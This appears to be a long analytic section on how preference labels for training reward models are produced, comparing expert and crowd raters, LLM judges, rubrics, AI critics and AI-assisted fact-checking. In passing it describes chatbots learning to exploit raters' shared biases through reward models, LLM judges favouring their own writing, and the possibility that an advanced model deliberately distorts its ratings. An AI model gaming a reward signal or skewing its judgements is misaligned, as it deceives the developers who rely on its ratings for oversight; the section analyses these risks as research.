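Experts can disagree about a single score for several reasons. Psychiatrists A and C could both check whether a reply says it comes from an AI, and if they differed about that, one would be wrong. They could also disagree about whether a recommendation to see a doctor counts as a statement of the chatbot's role, which depends on how they read the scale, or about whether every reply should carry a reminder, which depends on their values. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their approach before rating, so that developers can keep it with the scores. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which on the written scale means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive, a description that neither psychiatrist thought fitted.

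## Where raters' and experts' preference labels differ, and what follows for models

Experts who disagree with each other will also disagree with crowd raters. Disagreement between the two groups therefore means little unless it is compared with disagreement within each group. Few datasets allow this comparison, because several experts and several crowd raters have to label the same answers, and the developer has to record who chose what. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, is one dataset that does.

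### Two crowd raters and two experts

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd raters and two experts judged each comparison, marking a clear or slight preference for one answer, or a tie. They also said which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless.

MultiPref's experts needed a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the raters came from the recruitment site Prolific and that MultiPref's designers judged expertise from the raters' education. The experts had therefore studied the subject but hadn't necessarily worked in it, unlike the professionals who graded GDPval.

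MultiPref's designers assumed that raters within a group did not vary. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested this and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. Because each group had only two raters, these comparisons had no expert majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

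Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because comparisons where the members of each group agree among themselves are probably the easier ones. The figure for the whole dataset depends on how split groups are counted. If a split counts as a tie, the two groups prefer opposite answers in 2.5% of comparisons, which is the same 265 or so cases divided by a larger total. If a split counts as a preference for answer A, the figure is 29.8%.

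Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, an older chatbot test that both its designers and recruited experts had judged. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of the 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. Two groups of well-qualified judges therefore differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowd raters did.

### How much of the gap is between the groups

Much of the MultiPref gap may therefore have nothing to do with expertise. Suppose all four raters come from a single group and, on every comparison, each independently has a 65% chance of picking the more popular answer, a 20% chance of calling a tie and a 15% chance of picking the other answer. Two raters will then agree 48.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15²). The table shows what happens if a researcher splits such raters into two pairs and treats one pair as the experts.

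| | MultiPref | One group split into two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters in a pair disagree | 50.1% (experts) | 51.5% |
| Both pairs are unanimous | 27.6% | 23.5% |
| Unanimous pairs give different verdicts | 23.6% | 23.2% |
| Unanimous pairs name opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.1% |

The imaginary raters don't differ in expertise, yet they produce nearly the same figures as the real ones. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would lower the last two figures in the right-hand column, so part of the gap in MultiPref may well be a real difference between experts and crowd raters. But the 23.6% and 9.2% don't establish one. A better test would be whether an expert disagrees with a crowd rater more often than with the other expert, but Jha gives only the rate at which the two experts disagree.

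Zhang and colleagues studied why MultiPref's raters disagreed. Agreement across all four raters was only 0.27, measured by weighted kappa. Three of the researchers read 50 comparisons with clear disagreement and noted the likely causes, often more than one for each. The length of the answers contributed to the disagreement in 38% of them, formatting in 20% and an ambiguous request in another 20%. In 20%, both answers declined the request and raters preferred different ways of declining. Errors in an answer contributed in only 14%, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset.

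These counts probably understate the role of errors. If a rater misses a wrong income limit and prefers the friendlier answer, a researcher who also misses it will attribute the disagreement to style. A study of disagreements also can't find an error that all four raters overlooked.

### Why the ranking of six models did not change

Although the groups often disagreed, Jha found that they ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. MT-Bench's two groups of judges also agreed on the order of its six models.

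Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a model's win rate. If experts and crowd raters pick opposite winners in 9 of a model's 100 comparisons, with experts favouring the model in 5 and crowd raters in 4, its win rate differs by only one point between the two groups. In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels moved the six models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, chance alone would produce shifts of about one point if all the labels were independent, so these shifts are somewhat better evidence of a real difference between the groups.

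Two models next to each other in a ranking swap places only if the difference between their win-rate shifts exceeds the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbours in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping but did not.

Adding more models to the same range of about 20 points shrinks the gaps between them. Ten evenly spaced models would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 19.5% chance of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is 0.805⁹, or 14%, so the chance that at least one does is 86%. With twenty models, it is 99.97%. Public rankings often list more than twenty models, with smaller gaps between them.

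The estimate of 0.86 is rougher than it looks. Jha trusts the method because it gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, and resampling the real data also gives 28%. But the real models were not evenly spaced, and the method gives about 60% for their actual gaps, so the match is partly a coincidence. Jha also used only six models to estimate how far win rates shift, and assumed the shifts are independent. Some of the 1.9 points is also chance variation, which would shrink with more votes.

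Preference labels from raters and experts will probably give a developer the same answer about whether a new model is far better than an old one, but they may give different answers about which of two versions is better when the versions are less than a point apart.

### LLM judges side with the crowd

Jha also had three LLM judges compare MultiPref answers, showing each pair in both orders. All three agreed more with the crowd raters than with the experts. In comparisons where the judge made the same choice in both orders, the differences were 6.9 and 5.2 points for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 3.7 points for Google's Gemma. The method Jha had chosen in advance also includes the other comparisons. Under that method, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, two of which were too small to rule out chance.

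The reason is unclear. Jha withdrew an early explanation, that noise in the labels was weakening the judges' agreement with the experts, because the most consistent judge should then have shown the largest difference and instead showed the smallest. The judges may instead have learned crowd raters' tastes in training. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) offers some support for this. In its tests, Qwen models given an explicit criterion were less accurate when it pointed to the answer most people liked less.

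A developer who reports that an automatic judge "agrees with humans" should therefore say which humans. But the judges had larger faults than their tendency to agree with crowd raters. They reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the two answers.

### When more raters make the majority worse

A faulty answer can win a majority even when many raters see the fault. Suppose 30% of raters notice that answer B gives the wrong income limit and vote against B. The other 70% don't notice, and 80% of them prefer B because it is clearer and friendlier. B then gets 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the votes.

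If the same 30% notice the error but the rest have no shared taste and choose at random, B gets 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, of the votes. The table shows how often B wins the majority in each case.

| Number of raters | The rest mostly prefer B | The rest choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 35% |
| 3 | 59% | 28% |
| 101 | 89% | 0.1% |

The two columns have the same number of competent raters, but when the other raters all prefer polished outputs, each additional rater makes the wrong result more likely. A developer who knows only what share of raters notice errors therefore can't tell whether to trust the majority.

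A developer could reverse the result by getting more raters to notice the error. By the same calculation, B loses its majority once more than 37.5% of raters notice it, so raising the share from 30% to 40% would be enough (0.6 × 0.8 = 48%). Experts or well-prepared raters wouldn't have to be a majority of the pool, although with a lead that narrow, a small panel would still often favor B.

A reward model trained on every individual vote would give B a reward 0.24 higher than A's. If the developer instead trains it on the majority of every three votes, B wins 59% of the labels and its lead grows to 0.36, so majority voting strengthens the raters' shared mistake.

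Zhang and colleagues found that reward models are often as confident when raters are divided as when they agree. In reward models trained on MultiPref, the gap between the two responses' rewards was no smaller for comparisons on which raters clearly disagreed. Using the gap to tell divided comparisons from agreed ones worked slightly worse than guessing. Training on all the votes instead of the majority vote didn't help. A reward model designed to predict both the average opinion and how widely opinions vary did somewhat better.

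### How reward models respond to bad labels

Experiments with artificial noise confirm that reward models can learn from labels that contain many random mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted training labels and measured the results on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model gives the higher score to an answer known to be better. Shifting the labels left average accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing labels at random lowered accuracy more, but the decline was gradual and reached chance level only when every label was random. Accuracy fell most on difficult chat questions and reasoning, and fell little on safety questions.

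Real labeling mistakes are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that labels are least reliable for complex or ambiguous requests, and that a chatbot trained on the resulting reward model amplifies the errors. The amplification is plausible because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the reward model overvalues. If raters share a bias, such as the trust in an assertive tone that Hosking and colleagues found, the chatbot will learn to exploit it.

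Some evidence suggests that a substantial share of existing human labels are worth reversing. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to pick out doubtful labels in two datasets, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels in the first and 20% in the second. Chatbots trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The reversals must have done more good than harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether the original raters had missed errors, clicked carelessly or held minority tastes.

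### Verified labels

The clearest evidence that better labels make better reward models comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in which the same raters labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had notes on the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge that particular case. For the third, they followed a full protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run any code. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

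| Labels added to the starting data | Average score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With notes on each case | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers trained reward models on each of the three sets and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unaided judgement is therefore indistinguishable from no gain, while the gain of 3.2 is well outside that range. Because the same people did all the labelling, differences in expertise can't explain the larger gain. Their labels became far more useful when they had the means to check and were required to do so.

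Liu and colleagues also found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the model they started with. But a model trained on about 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8% of an early version of their collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Most of the collection's labels came from language models guided by human-verified examples, so the result doesn't show what human checking would achieve alone.

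These results are scores on tests of reward models. Liu and colleagues warn that a higher score on RewardBench often doesn't carry over to other tests, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee an equally improved chatbot.

### A few good labels among many ordinary ones

Developers can also use a small set of reliable labels to decide how much weight to give each label in a larger, less reliable set. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) started with 155,577 votes by users of LMArena, now called Arena. Their reliable set contained 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified people using rubrics or by automatic answer checks. The method trains a reward model on the votes, calculates how the model's errors on the reliable set would change if each vote counted slightly more, and adjusts the votes' weights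 accordingly.

On technical comparisons it had not seen, the reweighted model's average penalty was 0.578, 15% lower than when all votes counted equally. The penalty with equal weights must have been about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) that a model would get by always answering "50-50". By this measure, the reward model learned almost nothing from ordinary users' raw votes about which technical answers were better. It may still have picked the better answer more often than not, because overconfidence also raises the penalty. But the votes clearly contained useful information that reweighting could extract.

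Several of the researchers work for Arena, which has an interest in showing that its users' votes are valuable. Their result suggests that, for technical subjects, the votes are valuable mainly when someone with reliable labels can identify which votes are relevant. The result doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the reliable labels also differed from the votes in subject.

Recording individual votes can help even without such a set. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen label for each MultiPref comparison. They trained others on the same labels but taught them to leave a larger gap between the rewards when the four raters agreed more strongly. The change raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the test, from 52.6% to 55.6%, and matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using raters' response times as a sign of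 strong preference lowered the score.

Correcting for individual raters' habits may also help, at least when they give scores. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) estimated how each participant in PRISM used the 100-point scale, then used the corrected scores to relabel the comparisons and train new models. Accuracy on comparisons from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. On MultiPref, where raters compare answers directly, estimating individual habits improved predictions by only 0.5%, although Raj thinks the method is poorly suited to such data.

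### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether paying experts produces a better model than paying crowd raters to judge the same answers. Searches of the machine-learning literature found no experiment that trained reward models on expert and crowd labels of the same items and compared the results. The medical and translation literatures may contain one. Jha suspects that the differences between groups would affect reward models but did not test this.

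The studies that come closest to testing how better labels affect models also change something else. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) added comparisons of counselling replies to the HelpSteer2 dataset. Two experts checked a sample of the new labels and agreed with 92% and 85% of them. Reward models trained on the combined data improved on general tests as well as on counselling. But because the new labels were for new replies, the improvement could have come from having more data or a wider range of subjects.

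Expert labels may matter more now than they did for InstructGPT. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that reward models often already judge better than non-expert raters, in which case only the best human labels can improve them. But MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other so often that training on one expert's label per comparison might bring little benefit.

As a first experiment, a researcher could use MultiPref's existing labels to train one reward model on expert labels and another on the same number of crowd labels, then use each to train a chatbot. Choosing how to score the results would be difficult, because reward models tend to do best on labels from the raters they learned from. *TIGER* (2026) had three language models rate research ideas and trained a reward model on each one's ratings. When tested against one rater's labels, the reward model trained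 on that rater beat one trained on another by 8 to 9 points. In the MultiPref experiment, labels would probably look better if they came from the same group, crowd or expert, that marked the test.

Even votes by practising experts are an imperfect test of which model is better. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve models using 1,571 votes by clinicians on answers to their own questions. Half the votes took less than a minute. Among the 153 votes with a written reason, about a third cited depth and detail and only about a fifth cited accuracy. Clinicians also tended to prefer answers with more bold text. The researchers acknowledge that persuasive wrong answers could win too often. A fair comparison of expert and crowd labels would therefore need questions with independently checked answers, so that neither group's taste decides the result.

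## Whether training, written criteria or AI help can supply missing skill

Developers can get better labels without hiring experts, who are expensive. The raters in the Skywork experiment produced far more useful labels once they had to look facts up and run code. A developer could therefore keep its raters and try to make up for their missing skills with training, written criteria or an AI assistant.

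### Short courses

Irving and Askell hoped that training could turn ordinary people into good judges. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested three very short training courses on crd raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater read five passages from stories, local news articles or recipes and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. Without training, raters were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3, its larger successor.

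The first course added advice to the instructions. It told raters that repetition and factual errors could be signs of machine-written text, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. The second gave raters three practice passages and, after each guess, the right answer with a short explanation. The third showed each practice passage as part of a pair, one human-written and one machine-written, with the same opening prompt, and asked raters which was the machine's. The table shows the results for GPT-3. The last two columns are averages over the three kinds of text.

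| Training | Correct | Passages judged human | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only the gain from examples was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes on their own. Raters' confidence rose by about 15 points but their accuracy by only five. A developer who asked them whether the training had helped would therefore probably get too favourable an answer.

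The examples did change what raters paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 explanations from untrained raters and 150 from raters who had seen the examples. The share about form, such as spelling or tone, fell from 47% to 33%, while the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. Fewer raters relied on beliefs about what machines can't write, such as one untrained rater's belief that only a person would describe a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

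Looking in the right place helps a rater notice details, but a rater who examines a recipe's steps instead of its punctuation still has to know whether the dish would work. The trained raters also still disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.11. Apparently they were reading for content but finding different things in it.

The study is better evidence about attention than about rating skill. A machine can write a good recipe, so someone who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a recipe may still be able to judge its quality. Three practice passages are also very little training, but longer courses may not suit crowd raters. When Clark and colleagues tried a fourth method, in which people rewrote passages to make them sound more human, fewer than 30% finished and the researchers rejected more than half of the work.

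### Practice

More practice seems to help when raters can look up the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people from Prolific check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and compared their ratings with an answer key from high-quality human raters. Individual ratings matched the key 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the pool had more experience of the task. That is about 30% fewer mistakes.

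These raters probably didn't learn many facts that applied to the next sentence they checked. They may have learned which searches work and how closely a source has to match a claim. When the facts are on the web, that skill can partly replace knowledge of the subject. The rounds drew on the same pool but not necessarily the same people, so some of the gain may have come from weaker raters being more likely to leave.

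The raters Stiennon and colleagues closely managed at OpenAI also did well, but the researchers dismissed the weakest and trained the rest, so the results can't show how much the training contributed.

### What a rubric supplies

With a rubric, someone who knows the subject decides in advance what a good answer must contain, and the rater checks whether it is there. For the question about heating bills, a benefits official might write four criteria:

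- The answer gives 28,000 dollars a year as the income limit for a couple.
- It gives the deadline of 31 October.
- It explains where to apply.
- It contains no false statement about the scheme.

A rater who has never heard of the scheme can now tell that answer B fails the first two criteria. The official supplied the technical understanding when she wrote down the limit, and some of the judgement of purpose when she thought of the deadline. The rater mostly needs to notice details, but must also recognise the same limit when it is expressed differently. An answer that sets the limit at "about 2,333 dollars a month" meets the first criterion, but a rater who only searches the text for "28,000" will wrongly fail it.

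The fourth criterion leaves the whole judgment to the rater. If an answer invents a rule that applicants must have less than 5,000 dollars in savings, no specific criterion covers it, and only a rater who knows the rules or looks them up will object. The rubric also doesn't help the woman who asks on 30 October and needs the link at the top of the reply, unless whoever wrote it anticipated her situation.

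Whoever writes the rubric also has to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and answer B fails only those on the limit and the deadline. It scores 80%, while an accurate answer that fails three criteria on tone and layout scores 70%. Raters could apply every criterion correctly and still give the worse answer the higher score. If the limit and the deadline each count five times as much as the other criteria, B scores 8 out of 18, or 44%, and the accurate answer scores 15 out of 18, or 83%. Knowing how much an error matters is part of technical understanding, and in this example that knowledge is used only in setting the weights.

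### Evidence on rubrics

People rating chatbots that give advice about metabolic health agreed significantly more when complex questions were broken into precise yes-or-no criteria than when they used ordinary rating scales, according to thenote.app's research summary *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*. The yes-or-no criteria also cut evaluation time by more than half.

Higher agreement doesn't mean the ratings are right. Unlike one rater's mistake, which affects one label, a mistake in a rubric or in the answer key to a gold item affects every label that depends on it.

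Criteria also have to be narrow to have this effect. The psychiatrists who scored mental health replies had a written description of every score and still hardly agreed. The HealthBench physicians judged one criterion at a time and disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. A rater applying a criterion such as "explains the chatbot's limits" has to decide what counts as an explanation, but has almost nothing to decide when the criterion is "gives the deadline of 31 October".

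The Skywork experiment is the best evidence that guidance improves the labels themselves. Telling raters what to look for helped somewhat, but requiring them to check helped more.

Many recent tests of AI models rely on rubrics written by experts. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), professionals including 18 physicians, who averaged almost nine years of clinical experience, listed the most common tasks in their daily work, then wrote both the requests and the rubrics. Someone who makes up a request knows what its imaginary sender wants, so it is much easier for them to write down what a response must do to meet that need.

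A new question from a ChatGPT user has no rubric, and writing one would take an expert much of the time she needs to judge the answer herself. Rubrics therefore save the most expert time when many outputs answer the same question, such as when a developer compares models or trains one repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks. If the criteria are clear enough for any careful reader, a developer may not need a person to apply them. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists a test of research reports in which experts write the rubrics for 130 tasks and GPT-5.5 scores the reports one criterion at a time.

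### AI critics and planted bugs

An AI assistant can examine an output that nobody has written criteria for. In an early attempt at this at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to read a program and comment on its faults.

To get programs with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which biased the test somewhat against the models. Other contractors, from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the programs. Their median reported experience programming in Python was five years. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still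 each caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why they fell short. They thought the main reason was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The second was missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some of the bugs. The researchers ranked these reasons by impression, without measuring them. If this ranking is right, these experienced programmers lacked thoroughness more than technical understanding.

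One of their examples shows how the two can combine. A user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path begins with the folder's name. A file in a folder called "safedir2" would also pass this check, so the program is insecure. A reviewer who has never thought about how such checks fail can read the line carefully and see nothing wrong.

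Some contractors got a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often added their own. With this help, they pointed out more of the serious faults than contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than contractors without help. CriticGPT found most of the problems, and the contractors mainly removed false alarms. They had to understand the code to do that, so an AI critic is less useful to a rater who doesn't.

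The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have deferred to a confidently worded critique. Even so, many answers that one rater had approved apparently had serious faults.

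Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the gap between critics and contractors has probably grown. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether using their critic to help train a chatbot produced a better chatbot, and they warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels. If all raters use the same critic, they are likely to miss the errors it misses, and a majority vote won't fix this.

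### Evidence without a verdict

Experiments by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that the effect of AI help depends greatly on what the assistant shows. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts matched the answer key for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters in the first round.

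The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. For 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, this share was 62% or less. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This is only about 1.6 points higher than using the AI alone, because the human majority's 10.8-point advantage applied to so few sentences.

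Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

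Raters who saw everything did best when the AI was right but did worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Those who saw only search results and quotations benefited less when the AI was right but did no worse when it was wrong, and only this version significantly raised overall accuracy. When the researchers used majority votes from raters with this help for the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

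In another version, raters saw two complete arguments, one for calling the sentence accurate and one against. This resembles a single round of Irving and Askell's debate, without replies. The arguments neither helped nor hurt, and the researchers suspect raters may have ignored them.

The quotations saved raters the work of finding sources and gave them some of the information behind technical understanding, but raters still had to judge what the sources showed. Part of the benefit may have come simply from raters being more willing to answer. They could say that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but the researchers counted this as a mistake, so answering more often would have raised their scores even if their judgement hadn't improved.

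The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In the later round, quotations made no significant difference, and showing the assistant's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate than giving them no help. If a developer tests an assistant on new raters and then leaves it in place, it may eventually make them less accurate.

### Doctors and supporting citations

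Expert knowledge does not protect people from a mistaken assistant either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

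With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the corrections might have happened without CORA, because everyone got a second look at the question. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so it couldn't test this.

Chanda and colleagues assessed how well the physicians resisted bad advice by looking at the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong.

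| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |

Physicians were much more willing to follow CORA when they thought it had a source, whether or not CORA was right. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

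Judging the passages was itself a rating task for the physicians. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. Yet in 23 of the 48 decisions, a physician who had just chosen the right answer approved a passage as support for a wrong answer. The false positive rate was nearly half, even though the physicians had the relevant training and instructions to judge the passage separately from the answer.

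The figures don't prove that citations caused physicians to switch to CORA's answer. The researchers did not vary the quality of the passages, and physicians who were already unsure of their own answers may have been more likely both to think the passages supported CORA's answer and to switch to it. The percentages for wrong advice also come from very few decisions.

Jain and colleagues found quotations harmless and Chanda and colleagues found them potentially dangerous, but the two studies presented them differently. Jain and colleagues gave raters quotations without a verdict, so the raters had to work out what the quotations showed. Chanda and colleagues' physicians already knew which conclusion each passage was supposed to support when they read it. The physicians had also committed to an answer beforehand, which earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found can reduce over-reliance,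 but they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases.

Training people to be wary of AI may not be enough. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made clinicians less accurate even though they had taken a course in AI literacy. A developer could instead hide the AI's verdict until the rater has recorded what each source shows, though neither study tested this.

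### LLM judges in place of raters

If a human with an AI assistant does no better than the AI alone, a developer may prefer to pay only for the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians with CORA's help were no more accurate than CORA alone. In McAleese and colleagues' study, human-AI teams did not find a larger number of serious faults than the AI critic alone.

How well an LLM judge can replace experts probably depends on the task. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that a small OpenAI reasoning model, using the same validated rubric as human evaluators, scored summaries of medical records much as they did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818. Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper on AI in global health, still treats human experts as the gold standard for judging accuracy, empathy and suitability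 to the context, although it describes their assessments as costly and inconsistent.

Context is probably the hardest of these for a model to judge. An LLM judge can compare a summary with its source record, but judging whether medical advice suits a particular setting requires knowledge of what patients there can obtain and afford. A local clinician may have more of this knowledge than a model.

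LLM judges have other faults besides leaning towards crowd raters' preferences, including a bias towards their own writing. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased in this way and were sometimes more so. Developers therefore can't count on a more capable model to remove the bias.

This bias matters more in training than in a single test. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with equally good human ones and picks its own 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to score the judge's style about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4), and the chatbot would learn to imitate that style without giving better answers. A judge from another company wouldn't recognise the output as its own, but it could still favour habits the two models share.

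Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved. Models may have unexpected weaknesses, and a sufficiently advanced one might deliberately distort its ratings. They also argue that humans are by definition the better judges of what humans prefer. This last argument supports asking the people who will use an answer more than it supports paying a contractor to guess what they want, because the contractor may guess no better than a model.

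### Raters who delegate to AI

Some contractors have secretly used AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of the work. With only three interviewees, all anonymous, it is unclear how common the practice is on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

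The contractors who check other contractors' work may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar. They also may not use AI detectors, which one document calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work that comes back very quickly. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern, and not to tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

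Most of these signs appear in the rater's writing. A rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better, waits a few minutes and writes the justification in her own words shows hardly any of them. Ordinary gold items might not expose her either. A chatbot may well know the answers, so she could look like one of the best raters.

AI help doesn't have to ruin a label if the developer knows about it. OpenAI gave its contractors AI critics in 2024, and Skywork let its raters consult AI models. When a rater hides the help, the developer counts the AI's opinion as an independent human judgement. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a rater who secretly copied the AI fact-checker would have been more accurate than the average rater. But if every rater had copied it, their combined verdicts would have been correct on about 60.5% of the 280 difficult sentences instead of 71.3%, and adding the AI's verdicts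 to theirs would have been no more accurate than using the AI alone.

The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. A better rubric would not have changed that. Another contractor, who has trained models for various companies, sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. That is probably true of a single rater. Even if one rater in twenty always chose the worse answer, and 90% of the rest chose the better one, the better answer's share would fall only from 90% to 85.5%. Secret AI use could do more damage, because many raters may be copying the same few models and repeating their mistakes. To find these raters, a developer could add gold items that the leading models get wrong and careful people get right, and replace them whenever a new model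 can answer them.
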